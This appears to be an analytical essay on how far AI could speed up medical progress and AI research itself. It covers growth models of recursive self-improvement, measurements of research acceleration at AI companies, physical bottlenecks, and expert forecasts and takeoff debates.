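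*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) calls for caution about such promises. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In a summary of the essay, she objects that COVID-19 is a poor guide to other diseases because it runs its course in about two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. It was also an easy target for a vaccine, since most people's immune systems clear the virus, whereas hardly anyone's clears HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than 40 years later regulators have still not approved one.

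### Alzheimer's disease and ageing

Alzheimer's disease can begin in the brain 15 years or more before symptoms appear, so the best time to treat it may be when patients still feel well. The A4 trial tested this with the drug solanezumab in 1,169 older people who had no symptoms but had deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to the disease. Treatment lasted about four and a half years and did not slow their decline. The trial began in 2014 and its results came out in 2023, so three such trials in a row would take 27 years.

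Amodei expects better measurement to reveal what causes Alzheimer's, after which prevention might be fairly simple. He is less hopeful about reversing existing damage. AI can already help choose trial participants. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* reports that a model developed there predicts whether and how quickly people in early cognitive decline will develop Alzheimer's, three times as accurately as standard assessments. A trial that enrolled people likely to decline soon would show sooner whether a drug works, though it might not show whether the drug helps anyone at an earlier stage.

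Treatments for ageing would take even longer. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important tool still missing. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale.

However, researchers could detect the effect of a very strong drug without waiting for people to reach 150. About 3% of 75-year-olds die each year. If a drug halved that rate, following 1,000 of them for three years would probably be enough to show it. A drug that cut the rate by only 10% would need a trial of about 33,000 people over the same period. Neither trial could show how long the benefit lasts, but a drug that halved the death rate at 75 would be worth taking anyway.

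### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

Javorsky argues that data, regulation and money limit cancer research much more than intelligence does. She writes that, by some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet progress against cancer did not speed up to match. The five-year survival rate for cancer of the oesophagus was 20% when her father developed it in about 2011, and 21.9% fourteen years later.

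Her general claims about stagnation are too strong. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. She also describes drug approvals as flat for decades, but the FDA's main drug centre approved about twice as many new drugs a year between 2015 and 2024 as in the 2000s. The supposed doubling of medical knowledge largely reflects the number of papers published, many of which no one can replicate. We can't infer from a rapid rise in papers what a much better scientist could do with the reliable ones.

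She also calculates that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics chips covering the Earth. That assumes simulating everything in the body, but drug designers need to predict only a few outcomes, such as whether a molecule will damage the liver, and they could learn to do so from measurements. Her point that someone has to take those measurements is much harder to answer.

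Four of the ten obstacles she lists are about knowledge: measuring healthy people over time, validating early markers, replacing misleading animal tests and cleaning up scientific data. AI could plausibly help with all four. The other six concern funding, incentives, regulation and the governance of AI, and even a good proposal for addressing them needs someone with the power to adopt it.

Some of the obstacles overlap. Javorsky notes that a drug may work very well in 30% of patients and still fail a trial that measures the average effect. If it does nothing for everyone else, a trial open to all patients needs about 11 times as many people as one limited to those it helps. An AI that could identify those patients in advance would make the trial affordable, provided regulators accepted the smaller group.

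Her example of a market failure is halicin, a possible antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020. Patients still can't get it, which she attributes to the poor profits from antibiotics. Halicin may also be unsafe or ineffective in people, since nobody has completed the human trials needed to find out. But the poor profits help explain why nobody has paid for those trials. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of her essay, especially its objection to treating technology as the solution to everything.

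In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) start from a similar point but conclude that the biggest barrier is a world economy too small to provide the infrastructure that new medicine needs. If so, AI might do more for health by making everyone richer than by designing drugs.

### From having a cure to ending a disease

In *Hard Drugs*, a podcast about medical innovation, Dattani and Trefethen follow drugs beyond the laboratory and trials to manufacturing and delivery, and ask what besides algorithms it would take to eradicate a disease. That depends partly on the treatment. A factory can make the same pill for millions of people, but the cancer treatment CAR-T usually requires a laboratory to modify each patient's own immune cells. Javorsky puts its cost at about $500,000 and hopes that using donors' cells could cut it to between $10,000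 and $20,000. Finding a manufacturing method like that is a technical problem, so more intelligence should help.

Smallpox had a vaccine from 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. Most of those 181 years passed without a serious worldwide effort. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was still infecting more than 10 million people a year, and the campaign eliminated it in about ten years. Better delivery methods helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived hot climates, a forked needle let the same amount of vaccine protect about four times as many people, and health workers learned to vaccinate the people around each new case instead of entire populations.

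This supports Amodei's view that AI could improve vaccination campaigns. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise and one vaccination gave lasting protection. Polio, which Amodei himself gives as an example of a hard case, has had a vaccine since 1955 and still circulates.

Hepatitis C is a better test of how quickly modern medicine can deliver a cure. The virus slowly damages the liver, and pills available since 2013 cure more than 95% of patients within about three months. The first of these drugs, sofosbuvir, went on sale in the United States at $84,000 per course, though generic manufacturers could later make a course for about $100 or less. By the end of 2022, only about 36% of people with the virus worldwide had been diagnosed, and 20% had received the new treatment. About 1.6 million people a year were treated between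 2015 and 2022, while about a million caught the virus in 2022.

Poverty explains only part of this. US health officials reported in 2023 that only about a third of Americans diagnosed with hepatitis C over the previous decade had been cured. Many people with the disease feel well for years, and some of those at highest risk, such as people who inject drugs, have little contact with doctors. Egypt did much better with far less money. It tested nearly 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019 and offered cheap, locally made drugs to those infected.

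COVID-19 vaccines spread much faster, but unevenly. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get them "out to everyone". By the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with roughly one in ten in the poorest.

Amodei guesses that maybe half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Nine years after sofosbuvir was approved, a cure for hepatitis C had reached only a fifth of the people worldwide who needed it. To do better, governments would have to look for patients, including those who don't know they are ill, as Egypt did.

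## Whether AI research can accelerate itself: growth models and measurements

Most AI research takes place on computers, so it doesn't have to wait for mice to age or patients to recover. If an AI could do this research, each improvement might also make it a better researcher, and progress would keep getting faster. But progress could also slow down, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find.

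### The growth model

A standard economic model of research combines both effects. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of the same chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

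While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software then improves at a steady rate if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. Researchers call this ratio r.

Once AI does all the research, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

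Growth speeds up as the software improves if r is above 1, meaning that λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1. The table's figures are for a β of 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
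| 0.8 | 42 months | 242 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. At r = 1.2, the doublings speed up so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 93 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They point out that frictions usually slow such growth in real systems long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

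The time also depends on β. If β were 0.5 and r were still 1.2, ten doublings would take about 90 months instead of 70.

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If that cut the first doubling from 12 months to two, ten doublings would take only 40 months even at r = 0.8, though each would take longer than the last.

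### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r as the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected measurements of how long software takes to double in efficiency.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15–16 months |
| Translation | 4–6 months |
| Playing Go | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota | 25 days |
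| Language models, training | 8 months (95% interval 5–14) |
| Language models, cost of use | 3.6 months |

Forethought's estimate for language models is about six months. The training figure leaves out improvements after initial training, while the cost of use has also fallen because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software quality has probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

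Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. Its estimates put much of the probability above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below 1.

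The data are also compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on chips. Suppose software doubles in quality twice a year while the number of researchers doubles once. Counting only researchers, r is 2, which implies an explosion. But suppose the chips available for experiments also double twice a year and matter as much as researchers. Total effort then doubles 1.5 times a year, so each doubling of effort brings 1.33 doublings of quality. If AI took over the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling software quality would double only the labour, which is half a doubling of total effort. The effective r would then be 0.67, which implies a slowdown.

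A later Forethought forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. One reader objected that half the inputs to part of the forecast were guesses from five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers look better founded than they were. The wide range does show the uncertainty. An AI company could narrow the range by giving similar research teams different numbers of chips and comparing their progress.

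### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually have to test an idea for improving AI by training a model, so more ideas may not help much without more chips. How serious this bottleneck is depends on how well labour can substitute for chips. A common formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of labour and K the amount of computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The more negative ρ is, the less one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(L × K). The table shows total research effort as labour grows and K stays at 1.

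| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the last row, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the total effort. In the middle row, research would speed up a great deal before reaching a limit.

Forethought replies that better software makes experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments. These are good reasons to doubt the last row, but they don't show that the limit disappears.

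Some software improvements make a large difference only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computing power had not grown, the technique would have helped little. Past progress may therefore overstate how much software can improve on a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

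Training also takes time. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, mentions outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. In the example with r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes only 3.4 months, so by then a company would need to shorten its training runs or improve its models without retraining them from scratch. Forethought expects more efficient software to make shorter runs possible, but a company that uses the efficiency gains to train a bigger model won't finish any sooner.

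In practice the number of chips will keep growing for a while. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that it could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before running into limits such as the supply of electricity. That would take about six years at the current rate. An intelligence explosion during those years could use the added computing power as well as better software.

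### Research skills that AI has to learn

AI may also lack the data it needs to become a good researcher. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this objection in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI research involves judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires exists only in the heads of the people who do the work, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run.

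Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks that even then, gathering enough data would take months, the first attempt to train an AI on the recordings would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for training AI. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. For example, to build exercises that teach a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems.

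Davidson replies that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from far less data than AI does. He expects automated research to find a more efficient method quickly. Skills learned in one digital field would then help in others, and a small amount of real-world data might be enough to check that the method worked. Money could also help: AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their computing power.

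The objection seems weaker for AI research than for most other work. An AI that runs thousands of experiments produces a record of what worked, and a computer can score many of the results. But this record won't quickly teach the AI which five-year research programme to choose, because the results of such a programme take five years. Reed also expects automated researchers to be particularly bad at inventing fundamentally new approaches. If more efficient learning requires a new approach, Davidson's reply depends on AI having the ability that Reed doubts.

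### Faster progress at Anthropic

Recent measurements suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to confidential company information. It measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

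According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

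Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for thinking AI was the cause.

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning:

1. Capabilities depend on both software and computing power. If each contributed half of the old pace and computing power still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
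2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. With ρ at zero and the same number of chips, tripling research effort takes nine times as much labour. Doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ρ at −0.25, tripling the effort would take about 14 times as much labour instead of nine, and 12 is between the two. If ρ were −1, no amount of labour could triple the effort, so the speed-up, if AI caused it, is good evidence against the strictest version of the chip bottleneck.

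People can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. Today's models are far better, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI speeds up programmers now. But the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 12.

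The doubling may instead have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began to rise two to three times as fast around the time that reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with much more reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was visible in OpenAI's models in 2024 but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025.

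A new training method would produce one increase in speed, followed by steady progress at the new rate. nostalgebraist sees this pattern in the public data, though the data are sparse. If AI is instead increasingly speeding up its own development, progress should keep getting faster. A single doubling can't establish that r is above 1, because progress would also speed up at first if r were 0.8.

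Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is similarly cautious. He was surprised by how much research labour Anthropic gained from a fairly modest rise in the capability index, which makes the feedback loop look stronger than he had thought. But he finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and thinks the question "could still go either way".

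### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens.

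In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) presents this quantity, which he calls log-perplexity, as a measure that AI companies could share. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

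In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code from OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months if the new rate lasts, but about three years at the old rate.

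That depends on why loss began to fall faster. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would explain why loss changed so little for so long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The new rate is less than three times that average, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from how slowly loss fell in the earlier period.

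Measurement problems may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some of the earlier progress unless OpenAI corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

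Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they had capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of this progress is not reflected in loss. Among freely available reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

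Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan stresses that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning.

The capability indices don't show a jump matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss record is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement or that overall capability is growing seven times as fast.

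### Robots and electricity

The growth model describes only software. If A rose 1,000-fold on a fixed number of chips, the world would have far more AI researchers but no more robots or power stations. Doubling times in physical industry are mostly much longer.

| What doubled | Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity generation | 2000–2024 | 24 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 2017–2023 | 6 years |
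| World solar power capacity | 2022–2024 | 2.5 years |
| US military aircraft built per year | 1941–1944 | 16 months |

The aircraft figure shows how quickly output can grow when a government makes it a priority. But the United States achieved that growth partly by converting car factories and hiring millions of workers, and it could not have kept doubling production for long.

Robots that built more robots could avoid the shortage of workers. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Fully automated factories using current physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. They thought molecular nanotechnology might eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks, but that would require solving the problems of building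 with single atoms.

There were about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms fixed in one place. Ten doublings would bring the number to about 4.8 billion, more than the number of workers in the world. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, and 60 years at the recent growth rate.

Energy sets another limit. In a sunny place, a solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it. If all the energy from solar panels went into making more of them, and new panels started work at once, the number of panels would double about every eight months. For robot labour to double solar power within weeks, as Damon Binder estimates it could, panels would have to take much less energy to make, or a large supply of energy would have to come from elsewhere.

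Faster construction could eventually relieve the shortage of chips, but probably not in time for a very fast intelligence explosion. A new chip factory takes about a year and a half to more than three years to build, and its machines come from a few specialised suppliers. If AI went from human-level research to superintelligence within a year, it would have to rely almost entirely on chips from factories that already existed or were under construction when the year began.

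## What experts expect, and the beliefs that divide fast from slow takeoff

The growth models are consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown, so expectations about takeoff still depend heavily on judgement. Researchers have been collecting forecasts for a decade, and some of them are now old enough to check.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has helped run the largest surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimates were 2061, 2060 and 2047. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, took place only about a year after the previous one, but its median estimate was 13 years earlier.

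Other respondents in 2023 were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their median date for automating every occupation was 2116. An AI that could do every task could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, which is a good reason not to take either too literally.

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated what would happen in the two years after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within that time, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress. In all three surveys, a majority gave roughly even or better odds to the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. So most researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously, but the typical researcher in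 2016 didn't expect one to produce superintelligence within two years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also surveys a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first waves of the survey, with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

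In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this by 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

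The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had given lower ratings on average.

An earlier question described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. It asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, and their average answer for this one was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why that isn't the chance of the scenario, as many readers took it to be. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20%. The institute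 corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed this out. We therefore can't use the 23% as a forecast of rapid medical progress.

### How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 people. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

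Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, so a single surprise proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's near-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. Knowing more about AI helped with the Olympiad question, but even the experts thought gold was unlikely.

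Later forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The table adds examples from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey about AI in science, and from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem? | Experts, September 2025: 60% by 2040 | AI solved one in autumn 2026 |
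| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | Experts, December 2025: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| When will AI beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench? | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030 | No significant difference by July 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey had closed |

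Some of these misses are less serious than they look. The programming score is based on only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. AI has matched the superforecasters but not beaten them, and many of the superforecasters who predicted an early AI win also said it would mean little. The miss on the Millennium Prize forecast looks more serious. If the 60% were spread evenly over the roughly 15 years to 2040, the chance of a solution in the first year would have been only about 4%.

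Famous people in the industry have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had graded five by September. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but three of the four failures were about AI's effect on jobs or on how people work, which depends on more than AI's ability.

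In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in one forecaster's work. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, wrote a story about the years up to 2026. He correctly expected chatbots to turn into agents that write notes to themselves, but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. This record supports moving the panel's dates earlier for skills that a computer can test, but not for drug approvals or factories.

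### Yudkowsky and Christiano on gradual change

The best-known debate about takeoff took place in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice.

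He reasoned that before anyone builds a transformative machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. The name "slow takeoff" is therefore misleading, because his view implies larger effects earlier. In a fast takeoff, AI does relatively little to the economy until shortly before superintelligence, whereas in a slow one it has already transformed much of the economy by then.

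Yudkowsky replied that steady progress on some underlying measure can still look sudden to everyone else. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 might earn a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy for years without slowing the research. Some inventions depend on a missing idea. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that could fly, was not just a bigger version of earlier ones.

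They also argued about chimpanzees, which have brains similar to ours but have achieved far less. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so small changes could bring large gains. AI companies are trying hard to make AI useful, so they should pick up such gains as they appear. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Sales would jump once the company set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

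By 2026, AI had begun to speed up research at Anthropic while people were still involved, which is what we would expect from Christiano's argument. His economic test is still unresolved, since world output is growing at roughly its usual rate. Even when he made the argument, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano gave about the same chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers don't slow down. If it did, world output could still take four years to double afterwards, because factories and power stations take time to build. The economic prediction would then come true, but too late to provide the warning that made a slow takeoff seem safer.

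### Byrnes on a sudden new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed case for a sudden takeoff. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more as the brain does, instead of from larger language models. Once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks, between zero and 30 person-years of research might turn it into a superintelligence. His argument has three main steps:

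1. One basic design of brain lets people learn farming, surgery or nuclear physics. This suggests that a fairly simple learning method accounts for much of human intelligence.
2. Language models become useful early because they start by imitating people. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it might look unimpressive until its learning method was nearly complete.
3. By then the world will have huge numbers of chips and about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Researchers could use both at once.

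AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, is an example of what he has in mind. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating rose from about 2400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to about 4000, above that of the best. But earlier Go programs had taken many years to reach a good human level, and people could follow their progress.

Critics reply that early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, so the first useful one would need an enormous computing cluster and leave a lot of room for gradual improvement. Companies could also combine it with language models, which would spread out the gains. Evolution also found the human brain through many small, useful steps. Byrnes's side can answer that people copying a finished design may not get useful results at every step, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece might not run until someone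 fits the last piece.

Christiano has argued that AI's growing revenue is evidence against a sudden takeoff. He expects AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose a believer in sudden takeoff thinks it could begin when annual revenue is anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six are ruled out. The believer gave that outcome a one-in-three chance, while Christiano expected it, so it favours his view by three to one.

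Byrnes objected that he had never predicted the revenue of ordinary AI, and that his view doesn't imply a prediction, just as the conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. He is right that the calculation assigns him a forecast he didn't make. But if language models transform the economy before his new kind of AI arrives, takeoff will have been slow in the sense that matters for preparation.

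In 2023 Byrnes also expected language models to level off while still mostly assisting skilled people. Mathematical results from 2026 make that much less likely, at least for problems with checkable answers. These results don't rule out a better kind of AI, which language models could now help find.

### The positions of November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence over about three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

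Patel relies partly on signs of faster research at the AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But his main argument is a comparison with mathematics. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI can prove theorems but has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient. It can find out by trying the change, even if nobody understands why it works.

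In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel addresses Cindy Wu's objection that the hard part of AI research is choosing the right measure and producing data to train on. He suggests measures that should be hard to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also describes a study of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which ordinary AI researchers can do. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it doesn't show that AI could produce the data needed to learn surgery or management.

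In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He names the software feedback loop as the main source of disagreement, and thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that better AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips.

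He still expects much faster progress than the expert panel did that spring. The panel's forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, under a definition that excludes physical work, while he puts the chance of full automation by 2040 at about 50%. The panel answered before the autumn's results, so the gap may have narrowed since.

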